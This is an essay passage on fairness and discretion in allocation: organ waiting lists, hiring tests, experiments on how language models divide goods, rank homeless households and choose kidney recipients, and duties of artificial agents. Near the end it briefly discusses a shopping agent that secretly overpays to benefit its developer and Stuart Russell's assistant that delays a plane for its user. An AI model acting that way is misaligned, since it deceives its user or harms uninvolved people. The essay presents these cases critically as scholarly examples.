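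Rosenthal and colleagues found that officials skipped patients on the lists even when the organs were good. This suggests that avoiding waste wasn't the only reason. If it were, we would expect skipping mostly with poor organs and after many refusals. Some officials made open offers, which let a hospital give the organ to any of its patients. When officials ignored the lists, the organs went disproportionately to white and Asian patients and to college graduates.

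The share of recovered kidneys that nobody transplanted rose from about a fifth to more than a quarter between 2020 and 2023. Even more might have gone to waste without skipping, but the organisations cannot defend the practice just by pointing to the overall results. They would need to compare similar kidneys allocated in and out of list order.

An official uses discretion well when he sends a deteriorating donor kidney to the one hospital likely to take it. But if he routinely calls the same hospital first, he favours its patients, even if he has never met them. The patients passed over usually do not know it, so they cannot complain. In August 2024 the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees the transplant network, told the network to deal with the practice. Stopping the habit while still saving organs requires some record of how close an organ was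 to being wasted when officials departed from the waiting list's order.

### When managers overrule a test

In most of these cases we cannot tell what would have happened if officials had followed the rule. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li came closer to finding out in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), a study of 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare hiring with and without it.

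Employees stayed about 15 per cent longer after the test was introduced, which mattered to firms with high turnover. Managers sometimes made exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Their hires should have stayed longer if they made exceptions because they knew something the test didn't measure.

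Managers who made many exceptions might have worked in places where people leave sooner, so the researchers also looked at green applicants whom managers had passed over and then hired later. These applicants tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants hired before them. The managers seem to have often been mistaken or biased, although some of their exceptions may have been good.

This is stronger evidence than the St. Louis study in one respect, because the researchers observed how long people actually stayed, while those in St. Louis estimated the benefit of transitional housing. The two studies do not contradict each other, because the St. Louis caseworkers were not overruling a score, and the short rules they were compared with described the caseworkers' own habits rather than predicting who would benefit.

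The hiring result applies best to a service with a tested score and one agreed outcome. If a hospital aims to give livers to whoever will gain most, and its score predicts this well, many of its doctors' hunches would probably make the allocation worse. The result applies poorly when the score is flawed. At Stanford, a manager who had ignored the formula and vaccinated the residents on her Covid ward would have served the formula's aim better than the formula did.

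We can also learn little from it about need. A firm can check after a year whether an employee has stayed, but a housing service never finds out which of two people had the stronger claim. Call-centre applicants usually have no claim to the job. A manager who hires the wrong person therefore mainly hurts the firm, whereas a caseworker who makes the wrong exception takes a home from someone who was due it.

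Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a closer case in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Staff in Allegheny County use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow a wrong score, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. They evidently knew enough about the families to notice some of the errors.

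Workers who are allowed to overrule a score may still follow one they disagree with. Pokharel and colleagues describe interviews by Anna Kawakami and colleagues with workers who used the same tool. The workers used what they knew about each family to make up for the tool's limits, but pressure from their organisation sometimes led them to follow the tool's recommendation against their own judgement.

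## How do language models allocate when left to judge?

Researchers can give a language model the same allocation problem hundreds of times, which nobody can do with a caseworker or a surgeon. They can also change one detail and see whether the model's answer changes. Most of these experiments compare a model's choices with those of ordinary people. Close agreement would make a model more predictable to the people it serves, but a majority can be wrong about what is fair.

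### Dividing goods among other people

Hosseini and Khanna asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro to find the fairest way to divide a few goods among a few people. They gave each model ten problems, 100 times each, from a 2007 study in which Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had put the same problems to human participants. Newer models have since replaced all four.

One of the problems has three people, three goods and 5 units of money. The people value the goods as follows.

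| | Good a | Good b | Good c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Suppose person 1 gets a, person 2 gets b and person 3 gets c. If the money goes to person 2, everyone values their own share at 45, but person 3 envies person 1 because she values good a at 50. Giving her the money instead would raise the value of her share to 50 and end her envy, but it would leave person 2 with only 40.

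Of the human participants, 55.1 per cent proposed the equal division and 12.7 per cent the envy-free one. GPT-4o proposed the equal division in 8 per cent of its answers and Gemini in 2 per cent, while Claude and Llama never did. In another problem, 32.6 per cent of people chose the only perfectly equal division. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did. The models more often proposed efficient divisions, in which no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

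Two of the models chose very differently when given a menu, which suggests they are not indifferent to equality. Hosseini and Khanna offered the models four or five divisions, mostly the ones people had proposed most often. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal division more than 60 per cent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude picked it more than 70 per cent of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama still picked it less than 2 per cent of the time.

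GPT-4o and Claude may therefore have favoured equal divisions but failed to find them. In their explanations, the models often handed out goods one at a time to whoever valued each most. In the example, this gives both a and c to person 3 and nothing to person 1. The models also compared numbers wrongly and misapplied definitions of fairness. Telling GPT-4o that it cared about reducing inequality raised its share of equal divisions to only about 17 per cent, which also suggests that finding them was part of the difficulty.

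The answers also changed with the order in which the prompt listed the goods or the people. On Gert's definition this need not be favouritism, just as the umpire with the changing strike zone does not favour a team. But it would be hard to justify to someone who did not receive a good because the prompt listed her third.

### Judging one's own share

Han and colleagues put the model in the position of someone receiving a share. In one of their problems, four pirates divide ten items worth $241 in total to the model. The model gets a jacket and a rum barrel, worth $58 to it, and the other pirates get shares worth $17, $73 and $93 to it. It has to say whether its share is acceptable. The share is slightly less than proportional, since a quarter of the total would be $60.25, and the division is not envy-free, since two of the other shares are worth more to the model than its own.

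In an earlier study, 150 people each answered ten questions of this kind. Han and colleagues gave every model the same questions in the same order, producing about 1,500 answers per model.

| Model | Answers that matched the individual person's | Questions where the model's usual answer matched people's |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 67% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 63% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 73% |
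| GPT-5.6-Terra | 61% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55% | 60% |

The second column is higher because people disagree. If three people out of four accept a share and the model always accepts it, the model matches the majority but only 75 per cent of the individuals. Agreement is still modest, since random answers to a yes-or-no question would match half the time. Greater reasoning ability did not bring models closer to people's answers. The smallest model matched people best, and GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent, ranked in the middle.

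The models and people agreed most about very large and very small shares, where people also agree most with each other. For shares in between, the models were stricter than people. People accepted shares that met only a weaker test, such as envy-freeness up to one good, about half the time. Most models accepted them much less often, and the most advanced reasoning models almost never did, though they nearly always accepted a share if the division was envy-free.

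A model this strict could harm the person it negotiates for. When no envy-free division exists, it could reject every available deal, including ones that person would gladly have accepted.

Some participants could also swap their share for another pirate's, knowing how much each pirate valued the shares involved. When a swap would leave both sides at least as well off, every model made one in more than 80 per cent of cases, while people did so in less than half. But a substantial fraction of people made swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, which most models never did. Phi-4 and the two Gemini models were more likely than people to make swaps that helped only themselves.

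These swaps measure generosity more than fairness between other people. Someone who allocates hospital beds has no bed to give up, so a model that never makes a sacrifice in the pirate game might still treat patients even-handedly. The wording effects in the same study are more relevant to allocation. People judged 73 per cent of shares fair when asked whether the shares were acceptable, but only 31 per cent when declining to swap counted as judging a share fair. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure rose from 25 per cent with the first wording to 46 per cent with the second.

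Han and colleagues also used another language model to label the fairness test behind each answer, based on the reasoning that three of the models wrote before answering. When a model was shown only its own share, the test was usually whether that share was worth a quarter of the total. When it was shown all the shares and offered a swap, the test was mostly its own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. A second labelling model gave largely the same labels. If these labels are right, the person who writes the question partly determines which fairness test the model uses, perhaps without knowing it.

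Training on the human answers did not solve the problem. Phi-4 improved on some questions by repeating the most common human answer, without getting better at telling fair shares from unfair ones. Gemma's accuracy on the swapping questions fell by more than 40 per cent. Han and colleagues think the available data on human judgements are too limited for this kind of training.

### Patients who harmed their own health

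The pirates differ only in what they want, but patients can also differ in how they came to need help. People disagree about whether this affects their claims. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models on cases where one kidney is available for two patients. Patient A has no history of unhealthy behaviour. Patient B drank heavily, took drugs, smoked or ate badly, which may have contributed to the kidney failure.

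Seven of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. This made 19 configurations, each of which answered every version of a case in ten separate sessions. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, all released in April 2026, so these results are much more current than those for GPT-4o.

In the first set of cases, patient A had already received the kidney because of patient B's behaviour. The models rated B's responsibility from 1 to 5, answering the same questions people had answered in an earlier study by Lok Chan and colleagues.

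| Is patient B responsible for ... | People | Models with extended reasoning | Models without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| the behaviour? | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| the organ failure? | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| not being selected for the transplant? | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

On the first question, the 19 configurations averaged 4.43, almost the same as the human average. When patient B gave up the behaviour after the diagnosis, both models and people still held him responsible for having done it, but much less responsible for losing the kidney.

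In the second set of cases, participants had to decide who should get the kidney. Patient B had stopped the behaviour, and the doctor expected both patients to recover equally well and live equally long. Among people, 67.6 per cent chose patient A, 3.2 per cent chose patient B, and the rest preferred to decide at random. The models preferred to decide at random in 82.6 per cent of their answers. Models with extended reasoning chose patient A 9.4 per cent of the time, compared with 24.7 per cent for models without it.

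Part of the difference between the two groups of models comes from Llama 4 Scout, which did not use extended reasoning and chose patient A almost every time. The other ten configurations in its group averaged about 17 per cent. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern, but it gave the kidney to patient B in roughly a fifth of cases.

Running the same model with and without extended reasoning gives a cleaner comparison. Extended reasoning raised responsibility ratings for five of the seven models, bringing them closer to people's ratings. The average increase was more than 0.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, while ratings for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stayed about the same or fell slightly. But extended reasoning did not bring the models closer to people in allocating the kidney. They still overwhelmingly decided at random, and if anything did so more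 often.

Whether patient B had known the risks had little effect on people's choices but a large effect on the models' choices. Models without extended reasoning chose patient A in 37.4 per cent of cases when B had known that his behaviour could cause kidney failure. This fell to 12.6 per cent when neither B nor most people around him knew and he had no easy way to find out. If someone had wrongly told B that the behaviour was safe, the models treated him much as if he had never had the information. It made almost no difference whether the bad advice came from a person or an AI system.

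Hosseini and colleagues found similar results for a lung cancer treatment and for hip surgery, although they had no human answers for those two settings. In the hip example, smoking doesn't cause the disease, but it makes infection and slow healing after surgery more likely. On average, the models chose the non-smoker in 23 per cent of the hip cases, compared with 16 per cent for kidneys and 12 per cent for lung cancer. The increase came from a few models and was not statistically significant overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning chose the non-smoker in 85 per cent of the hip cases, but never in the other two settings. It may have treated smoking as a reason to expect a worse result, but not as a reason for blame.

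### A principle, or a failure to act on one?

One explanation is that the models applied a defensible principle. Both patients need the kidney equally and would benefit equally. If past behaviour does not weaken a claim to treatment, their claims are equal, and Broome would give them equal chances. We can consistently hold someone responsible for a misfortune and still think he should get an equal chance of help, just as firefighters do not leave a man until last for causing the fire by smoking in bed.

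The models' other answers fit this explanation. When asked whether it would be unfair to decide based on patient B's behaviour, the models gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, while people gave 3.9. Hosseini and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning in cases where a model had rated B highly responsible but still decided at random. In the large majority of these cases, the model acknowledged his responsibility but set it aside for the sake of fairness or equal treatment.

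Hosseini and colleagues describe this both as a stable commitment to fair procedure and as a deficit in turning moral knowledge into action. On the second interpretation, the models can judge responsibility and can allocate a kidney, but do not connect the two tasks as people do. A doctor who sees a model hold patient B responsible might wrongly expect its recommendation to reflect that judgement.

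Training may be the cause. Developers penalise answers that look discriminatory, so a model might learn to avoid choosing between patients whatever the merits. Hosseini and colleagues reply that the models also rate the alternative as unfair, but the same training could have produced those ratings. The models' written reasoning is also weak evidence of why they chose as they did, because a model can write a plausible justification for a choice that has some other cause.

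*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), an earlier study by John Dickerson and colleagues, found that models rarely chose to toss a coin in a similar setting. In Hosseini and colleagues' study, models still preferred to decide at random when the option used wordings such as "flip a coin" and "leave it to chance". Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies' results to their own cases, where the patients differ only in the unhealthy behaviour. If the models were generally reluctant to choose, we would expect them to decide at random in many kinds of allocation, so the difference counts against that explanation, although the two studies did not test the same set of models.

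The principle that responsibility should never affect treatment explains the choices of the models with extended reasoning better than those of the others. A model that held this principle would have no reason to choose patient A more often when B had known the risks, yet the models without extended reasoning chose A about three times as often in that case. Some of them may have weighed responsibility against equal treatment and put responsibility first only when B was fully informed.

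Neither explanation makes the majority's answer correct. The people in the earlier study were mostly Western and educated, and about a third of them did not give the kidney to patient A. An ethics committee might well agree with the models. But the hospital should know which principle a model applies before asking it for advice, and it could not learn this from the model's ratings of responsibility.

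### Ranking real households

The two kidney patients differed in only one respect, whereas a housing service has to compare hundreds of households that differ in many. Pokharel and colleagues tested models on both simple and realistic versions of the housing task.

In the simple version, eight models decided which household in each of ten pairs should get transitional housing, as 458 people had done in an earlier experiment. When the models saw only facts such as income, disability and family size, each usually made the same choice when shown the same pair again, but followed no clear principle across pairs. The people in the earlier experiment had chosen in much the same way.

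The models became far more consistent when given only a prediction of each household's risk of becoming homeless again. All except GPT-3.5 Turbo then tended to give transitional housing to the lower-risk household. This may be a reasonable way to get good results from scarce housing, but under American federal policy, services should put the most vulnerable first. Adding a risk score to a prompt could therefore move a model away from the policy it is supposed to carry out.

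In the realistic version, Pokharel and colleagues had each model rank the St. Louis households twice from their questionnaires. They measured agreement between rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. With n households and no ties, it equals

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a household's places in the two rankings. Suppose one run ranks four households A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C. Every household has moved one place, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. The real rankings agreed much less than this.

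| Rankings compared | 325 single adults | 698 families | 561 young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, first and second run | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek 7B, first and second run | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama and VI-SPDAT score (each run) | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
| DeepSeek and VI-SPDAT score (each run) | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |

The St. Louis services also used a second official score, which measures medical frailty. Its correlations with the models' rankings were between −0.03 and 0.16. The published tables do not report a correlation between the two models' rankings, but households with higher VI-SPDAT scores tended to come slightly lower in Llama's rankings and slightly higher in DeepSeek's.

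A model that disagrees with the VI-SPDAT is not necessarily wrong, since people often got different scores when they answered it twice. Disagreement between a model's own runs is more serious. When DeepSeek ranked the young people a second time, the new order was almost unrelated to the first, so a homeless teenager's place in the queue would have depended largely on which run the service used.

Pokharel and colleagues also estimated which questionnaire answers most influenced each ranking. The five most influential answers were mostly different in the two runs. The few that appeared in both sometimes raised a household's priority in one run and lowered it in the other. Part of the instability may also have come from comparing different pairs in each run.

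These results come from small, older models. The questionnaires were confidential, so the researchers could use only models that ran on their own computers. They chose two with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The newer models in the transplant study were more consistent. The typical configuration gave its most common rating in 63 to 84 per cent of sessions, depending on the question. But rating one short scenario is much easier than ranking 698 families, so this is weak evidence that the newer models would produce a stable waiting list.

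### Contradictions within a run and changes between runs

A model's ranking can be unreliable because its choices contradict one another, or because they are consistent but change when the model is asked again. *Can LLMs Rank?*, by Pokharel and colleagues, measures these problems separately.

They count contradictions with the coefficient of consistency, which Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith devised to assess judges who compare things in pairs. A circular triad is a set of three households that the model ranks in a circle. If T is the number of circular triads and T_max is the largest number possible for a group of that size, the coefficient is

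ζ = 1 − T / T_max.

Suppose a model compares every pair among four households and puts A above B, C and D. It also puts B above C, C above D, and D above B.

- The four households form four sets of three. The three sets that include A are consistent, because A comes first and the other two have a clear order. Only B, C and D form a circle, so T = 1.
- For an even number of households n, T_max is n(n² − 4)/24. With four households, this is 4 × 12/24 = 2.
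- The coefficient is therefore 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

A practitioner can calculate T from each household's wins, without checking every set of three. If household i wins sᵢ of its comparisons, then T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2. In the example, A wins three times and the others win once each, so T = 4 − 3 = 1, as before.

Tossing a coin for every pair of four households would give an average coefficient of 0.5. Each set of three has a one in four chance of forming a circle, so we would expect one circle among the four sets. With 30 households, coin tossing would give an average coefficient of only about 0.09. A coefficient of 0.5 is therefore much stronger evidence of consistent choices when there are 30 households than when there are four.

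Pokharel and colleagues measure stability between runs with another rank correlation, Kendall's τ. It is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The rankings A, B, C, D and B, A, D, C agree on four pairs and disagree on two, so τ = (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33.

A program can have either kind of reliability without the other. If it shuffled the households at the start of each run and answered every comparison from that order, it would never contradict itself within a run, but its rankings from different runs would be unrelated. Another program might repeat the circle among B, C and D in every run and still produce the same final ranking.

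Three small models showed a similar split. Pokharel and colleagues tested versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the three groups of homeless households and on records of emergency patients. Llama contradicted itself least in all four datasets. Qwen had the most stable rankings in all four, but contradicted itself most in three. A service that checked only one of these measures could choose the wrong model.

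More comparisons may be enough to stabilise the rankings. The researchers simulated a judge with a coefficient of consistency of about 0.86 comparing 30 candidates. When two runs each used a fifth of the judge's verdicts, τ was about 0.55. It rose steadily as the runs used more verdicts and reached 1 when both used all of them. The coefficient of consistency stayed about the same because it measures the quality of the verdicts, not their number.

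A service could therefore use a pilot with 30 households, which needs 435 comparisons, to estimate how often a model contradicts itself. In the real data, this rate hardly changed with the number of households sampled, as expected, because three households drawn from a random subset are just as likely to form a circle as three drawn from the whole list. The pilot is less useful for predicting stability, because τ increased as more households and comparisons were added.

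Contradictions in the model's choices also matter to applicants. In the example, those choices provide no coherent reason to house B before C or D. Any method that turns them into a ranking must still put one of the three applicants first, perhaps because of the order in which their files arrived. An open lottery among the three would at least give each a known chance.

### Names, race and gender

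A model that never contradicted itself could still rank every applicant of one race last. None of these five studies tested whether changing a person's name, race or gender changes what a model gives them, and there is little direct evidence on real allocation tasks.

The closest evidence comes from kidney transplants. Pokharel and colleagues cite *Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray and colleagues, 2025) as showing that small changes to the input can shift how demographic groups fare when models rank patients. Murray and colleagues used the Borda count, a voting method that gives points by rank. With four patients, the first gets 3 points, the second 2, the third 1 and the last none.

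Such a measure can reveal a disparity that a count of winners would miss. Suppose two men and two women are equally suitable for a kidney, and a model puts a man first in half of its rankings and a woman first in the other half. When a man comes first, the other man comes second, but when a woman comes first, the other woman comes last. Men and women receive the same number of kidneys, but the men average 2 points and the women only 1. If a second kidney became available, the women would receive fewer kidneys than the men.

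Other studies vary the judge's identity instead of the patient's. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that models' moral reasoning varied substantially when they took on personas from different social groups, and Sorin and colleagues (2025) studied how a persona affects a model's ethical decisions. This matters if an agency tells its model to answer as a particular kind of person. But persona effects don't show whether a model treats black and white applicants alike, because it could do so even if its answers change with the persona, and it could fail to do so under a single persona.

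The most direct test for bias is to give a model the same file twice, changing only the name. With models as erratic as those that ranked the St. Louis households, one such test would show very little, because the household's rank might have changed just as much if the name had stayed the same. Suppose a name raises a household's chance of winning a comparison from 50 to 55 per cent. By a standard rule of thumb, researchers would need about 1,600 independent comparisons under each name to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A bias of that size could still affect many people if many agencies used the same model.

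A model can also disadvantage a group even when the prompt doesn't include names or race. When Hosseini and colleagues varied what patient B had known, the models were more lenient if he had lacked access to health information. The researchers point out that this would favour patients from communities with less access to such information. Some people would see that as a fair allowance for disadvantage, while others would object that it has nothing to do with how badly a patient needs a kidney now.

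Missing answers could have a less defensible effect. In the St. Louis rankings, refused or unrecorded answers were sometimes among the strongest influences on a household's place. If some groups trust officials less, they may leave more questions unanswered, and removing names from the files would not fill those gaps.

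## Should an artificial agent favour anyone?

People usually justify favouring someone by pointing to a friendship, a family tie or a project that gives their life meaning. A program that assigns hospital beds has none of these. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, argue that nothing makes today's autonomous systems better or worse off, and conclude that these systems have no special obligations and no prerogative of the kind Scheffler describes to favour themselves.

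We expect judges and housing officials to set their own interests aside at work, and we could expect the same of artificial agents, even though future systems might have interests. So if an artificial agent may favour someone, the justification probably has to come from people, such as those who write its program or those it works for.

### An artificial spectator

Perhaps a machine is useful because it has no attachments, like the unconnected third person Adam Smith called the impartial spectator. Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, suggests that software could help fill this role.

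Tomczak has three familiar criticisms of Smith in mind: the spectator we imagine shares our society's prejudices, Smith gave no clear procedure for consulting it, and we cannot tell in advance whether its advice is justified. A model trained on the circumstances of many different people might have fewer local prejudices than any one person's imagination, and we know how to consult it. But he concedes that if the imagined and artificial spectators disagree, we may have no way to tell which is right.

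He also worries that a model trained only on data from our society will repeat its prejudices and amplify them. Suppose doctors wrongly assume that disabled patients gain little from transplants. A model trained on their notes reproduces this assumption, the doctors take its output as independent confirmation, and their next notes are added to the training data.

Smith's spectator also needs sympathy, which involves understanding other people's feelings. Tomczak thinks that following moral rules is no substitute for it, and that nobody has managed to mechanise moral reasoning and the emotions that go with it. How much this matters depends on the spectator's task. The spectator can catch a doctor who moves a friend up the list just by noticing that she ranked him above patients with the same medical facts. But it needs some grasp of what unbearable itching is like to compare two years of it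 with a small risk of death. A model may have been trained on thousands of accounts of such itching, but Young's doubts about people who judge lives they have never lived apply even more strongly to a model.

Tomczak wants people to use the artificial spectator as a second opinion that they can challenge, and to remain responsible for the decision. This proposal is modest and plausible. He also suggests that a decision-making program could consult several moral agents, each dedicated to one ethical problem. The program would still need a way to weigh their advice.

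### Programming before anyone knows who will lose

Francis and Karhu argue that a natural view, which they call the Reduction to Acts Thesis, is false. On this view, we may program a machine to do something in a given situation if and only if an impartial person would be permitted to do it there. It would then make no difference that a programmer decides months in advance, whereas a doctor at the bedside can see whom her decision will hurt.

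In the main example, a medical robot is treating three unconscious patients, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, whose blood types are A, B and AB. Their disease will soon develop into the same form in all three, and forms A, B and AB are equally likely. Each form kills the two patients whose blood type doesn't match it and spares the third. A drug reverses this, killing the matching patient and saving the other two, but the robot must give it to all three or to none.

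If the disease has taken the A form, giving the drug would save Bianca and Annabelle but kill Ali, who would otherwise live. Most people think a doctor must not do this. But before anyone knows which form the disease will take, the drug reduces each patient's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3. It therefore seems permissible to program the robot irreversibly at that stage to give the drug later, even though it will be obvious by then whom the drug will kill.

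A critic could say that we should reject the drug now because, whichever form the disease takes, we would judge the drug wrong if we had full information. Francis and Karhu answer by imagining a separate drug for each patient. Ali's drug reduces his risk from 2/3 to 1/3 and affects nobody else, so the doctor should surely give it to him. The same is true of Bianca's and Annabelle's drugs. But giving all three drugs has exactly the same effect as giving the single one. This is a strong reply, because the doctor never has to trade one patient's life for another's.

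Johann Frick objects more generally that a procedure is permissible only if every stage can be justified to each person at the time, including the stages a machine carries out. Otherwise, a doctor would be allowed to start a machine that picks ten of 100 paralysed children by lottery, kills them in medical experiments and uses the results to cure the other 90. Beforehand, each child might be better off with a 90 per cent chance of a cure and a 10 per cent chance of death, but starting the machine still seems monstrous.

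Francis and Karhu reply that only people's choices need justifying, such as the choice to start the machine. They also doubt that Frick's test explains what is wrong here. A button could instantly kill ten children at random, after which researchers would study the bodies and cure the rest. Pressing it seems just as bad, although no identifiable child is harmed at a later stage. The reply works against Frick's test, but it leaves two cases in which a procedure may be wrong even though it is in everyone's interest beforehand. Francis and Karhu claim only that such an interest provides some justification.

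Their argument has limited use in allocation because it needs the uncertainty to be spread fairly evenly, and in practice it often isn't. If the disease had a 60 per cent chance of taking the A form, the drug would raise Ali's risk from 40 to 60 per cent, and he could object to the program before it ran. The designers of Britain's liver score did not know any future patient's name, but anyone could work out that counting only five years of survival would remove most of young patients' advantage.

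The argument also works best when nobody can interfere later. If a doctor can switch the robot off, and ought to do so once she sees that Ali will die, there was little point in programming it. Francis and Karhu suggest that a fair procedure might sometimes bind us to its result. Suppose ten people can have 10 units of some good each, or eight can have 12 while two have 5, which gives a higher average of 10.6. If a lottery has already decided who will get the small shares, it may be right to carry out the result, even if we would have divided the good equally without a lottery. A hospital could defend its computer's ranking in a similar way, but only to patients who had a fair chance under it.

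Another argument for fixed rules depends on publicity. If kidnappers know that police robots will answer any hostage-taking with lethal force, there may be no kidnappings, even though ordering such an attack in an actual case would be wrong. A housing agency might likewise announce that its software rejects every application containing a deliberate lie. An official facing a desperate family might feel bound to forgive the lie, but the announcement could stop most people from lying. The argument fails if applicants don't know about the policy or don't believe it.

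### Cars that protect their passengers

Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan studied whether people would accept an impartial self-driving car that might sacrifice them. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports six online surveys with 1,928 participants in total. In one survey, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Yet participants preferred to own a car that would protect its passengers. They were about a third as likely to consider buying a self-driving car if the law required it to minimise deaths.

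This combination is not simply hypocrisy. Suppose people are passengers as often as pedestrians, and each unavoidable collision will kill either one passenger or two pedestrians. Each collision then kills one person if every car minimises deaths, and two if every car protects its passenger, so everyone is safer when all cars are impartial. But whatever other people buy, each buyer is safer in a protective car, so a free market may leave everyone less safe.

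Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller concluded in 2017 that the law should impose one ethics setting on all cars. Like the argument for the medical robot, theirs appeals to what is in everyone's interest beforehand. It has the same weakness, because someone who goes everywhere by car and rarely walks might be safer if all cars protected their passengers. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan also warned that regulation could lead to more deaths if it put people off buying cars that were safer overall.

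Manufacturers can't ignore these collisions just because they are rare. Francis and Karhu calculate that if each car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of facing a particular choice, there is only a 0.0045 per cent chance that no car in a fleet of 100,000 will face it.

In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues collected about 40 million decisions from people around the world. Participants strongly preferred to save more lives, but only slightly preferred to save pedestrians over passengers. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray showed in 2020 that people's answers depend on how the question is asked. When people could choose to have a car treat everyone equally, regardless of features such as age or sex, most did. All these studies measure what people say about imaginary crashes, which may not match which cars they would buy.

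In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving prohibited cars from distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age, sex or physical condition, and from offsetting one victim against another. It allowed general programming to reduce the number of injuries. It also held that people involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved, so a car could not save its passenger by swerving into a bystander.

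The commission favoured bystanders over passengers, but not out of partiality. Passengers chose to travel by car and bystanders did not, which arguably gives bystanders a stronger claim. How the rule applies to ordinary driving is less clear, since a car that keeps well away from lorries may pass closer to cyclists and shift a little risk onto them every day.

### Loyalty to the user

A car buyer who wants protection expects the car to act on her behalf, and many people expect the same of software assistants. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) call a system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes any that remain transparent, and prioritises the user's interests. They were mainly concerned about companies whose assistants appear to help users while steering them towards whatever makes the company money.

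In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) describe a user who asks an agent to find an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and $450, but buys it at the higher price because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets what she asked for and may never learn about the lower price. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty in agency law, which requires agents to act for the benefit of the principal, the person they represent.

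Loyalty can conflict with good motives as well as greedy ones. Riedl and Desai also regard an agent as disloyal if it pays more because the seller is committed to ending animal cruelty, a cause that fits the values its developer trained into it. That seems right if the user would object. But if she cares about animals herself, paying a little extra may serve her better, and the agent could ask her.

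An artificial agent can have a duty to favour someone even if it has no attachments, because the duty comes from its role, just as a defence lawyer's duty to a client she dislikes comes from hers. The role explains why the agent should put its user before the company that made it, but not how it should treat everyone else.

Stuart Russell has described how loyalty could go wrong. A user has accidentally arranged dinner with the secretary-general on the same evening as his twentieth anniversary dinner with his wife, so his assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that a truly loyal assistant would reflect the user's own values and manners, and few users would want to strand a planeload of people. They admit that this offers no protection when the user wouldn't mind. For more advanced assistants, they suggest settings that fix how much other people's interests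 count, with a required minimum.

That minimum works like the inverse of Scheffler's multiplier. If other people's interests must count for at least a quarter as much as the user's, the assistant may put her first unless someone else has more than four times as much at stake.

An agent can also owe loyalty to several people. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) apply the law of fiduciaries, such as trustees and doctors, who owe loyalty and care to the people relying on them. They suggest that designers identify the people relying on a system, work out their best interests and, if there are several people, combine those interests into a single objective.

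A fiduciary with several beneficiaries may also have a duty of impartiality, though this doesn't require equal treatment. Company directors, for example, may give different weights to different classes of shareholders as circumstances change, but they may not let self-interest or favouritism influence the balance. Benthall and Shekman add that the fiduciary should be guided by the purpose of the relationship. The duty is therefore close to Hooker's account of applying a rule impartially, except that the purpose of the relationship, rather than a rule, determines which differences between people are relevant.

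### What developers ask of their models

Developers have had to decide whom an artificial agent acts for. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts, from people whose interests Claude should only take into account. The principals are Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users of those products. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users, but they may not turn it against users' basic interests.

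Anthropic asks Claude to be considerate towards people it isn't acting for, but not to advocate for them. If Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate to the other side without representing their interests. Most human professionals work under a similar standard, which lets Claude favour one side's goals as long as it deceives neither side.

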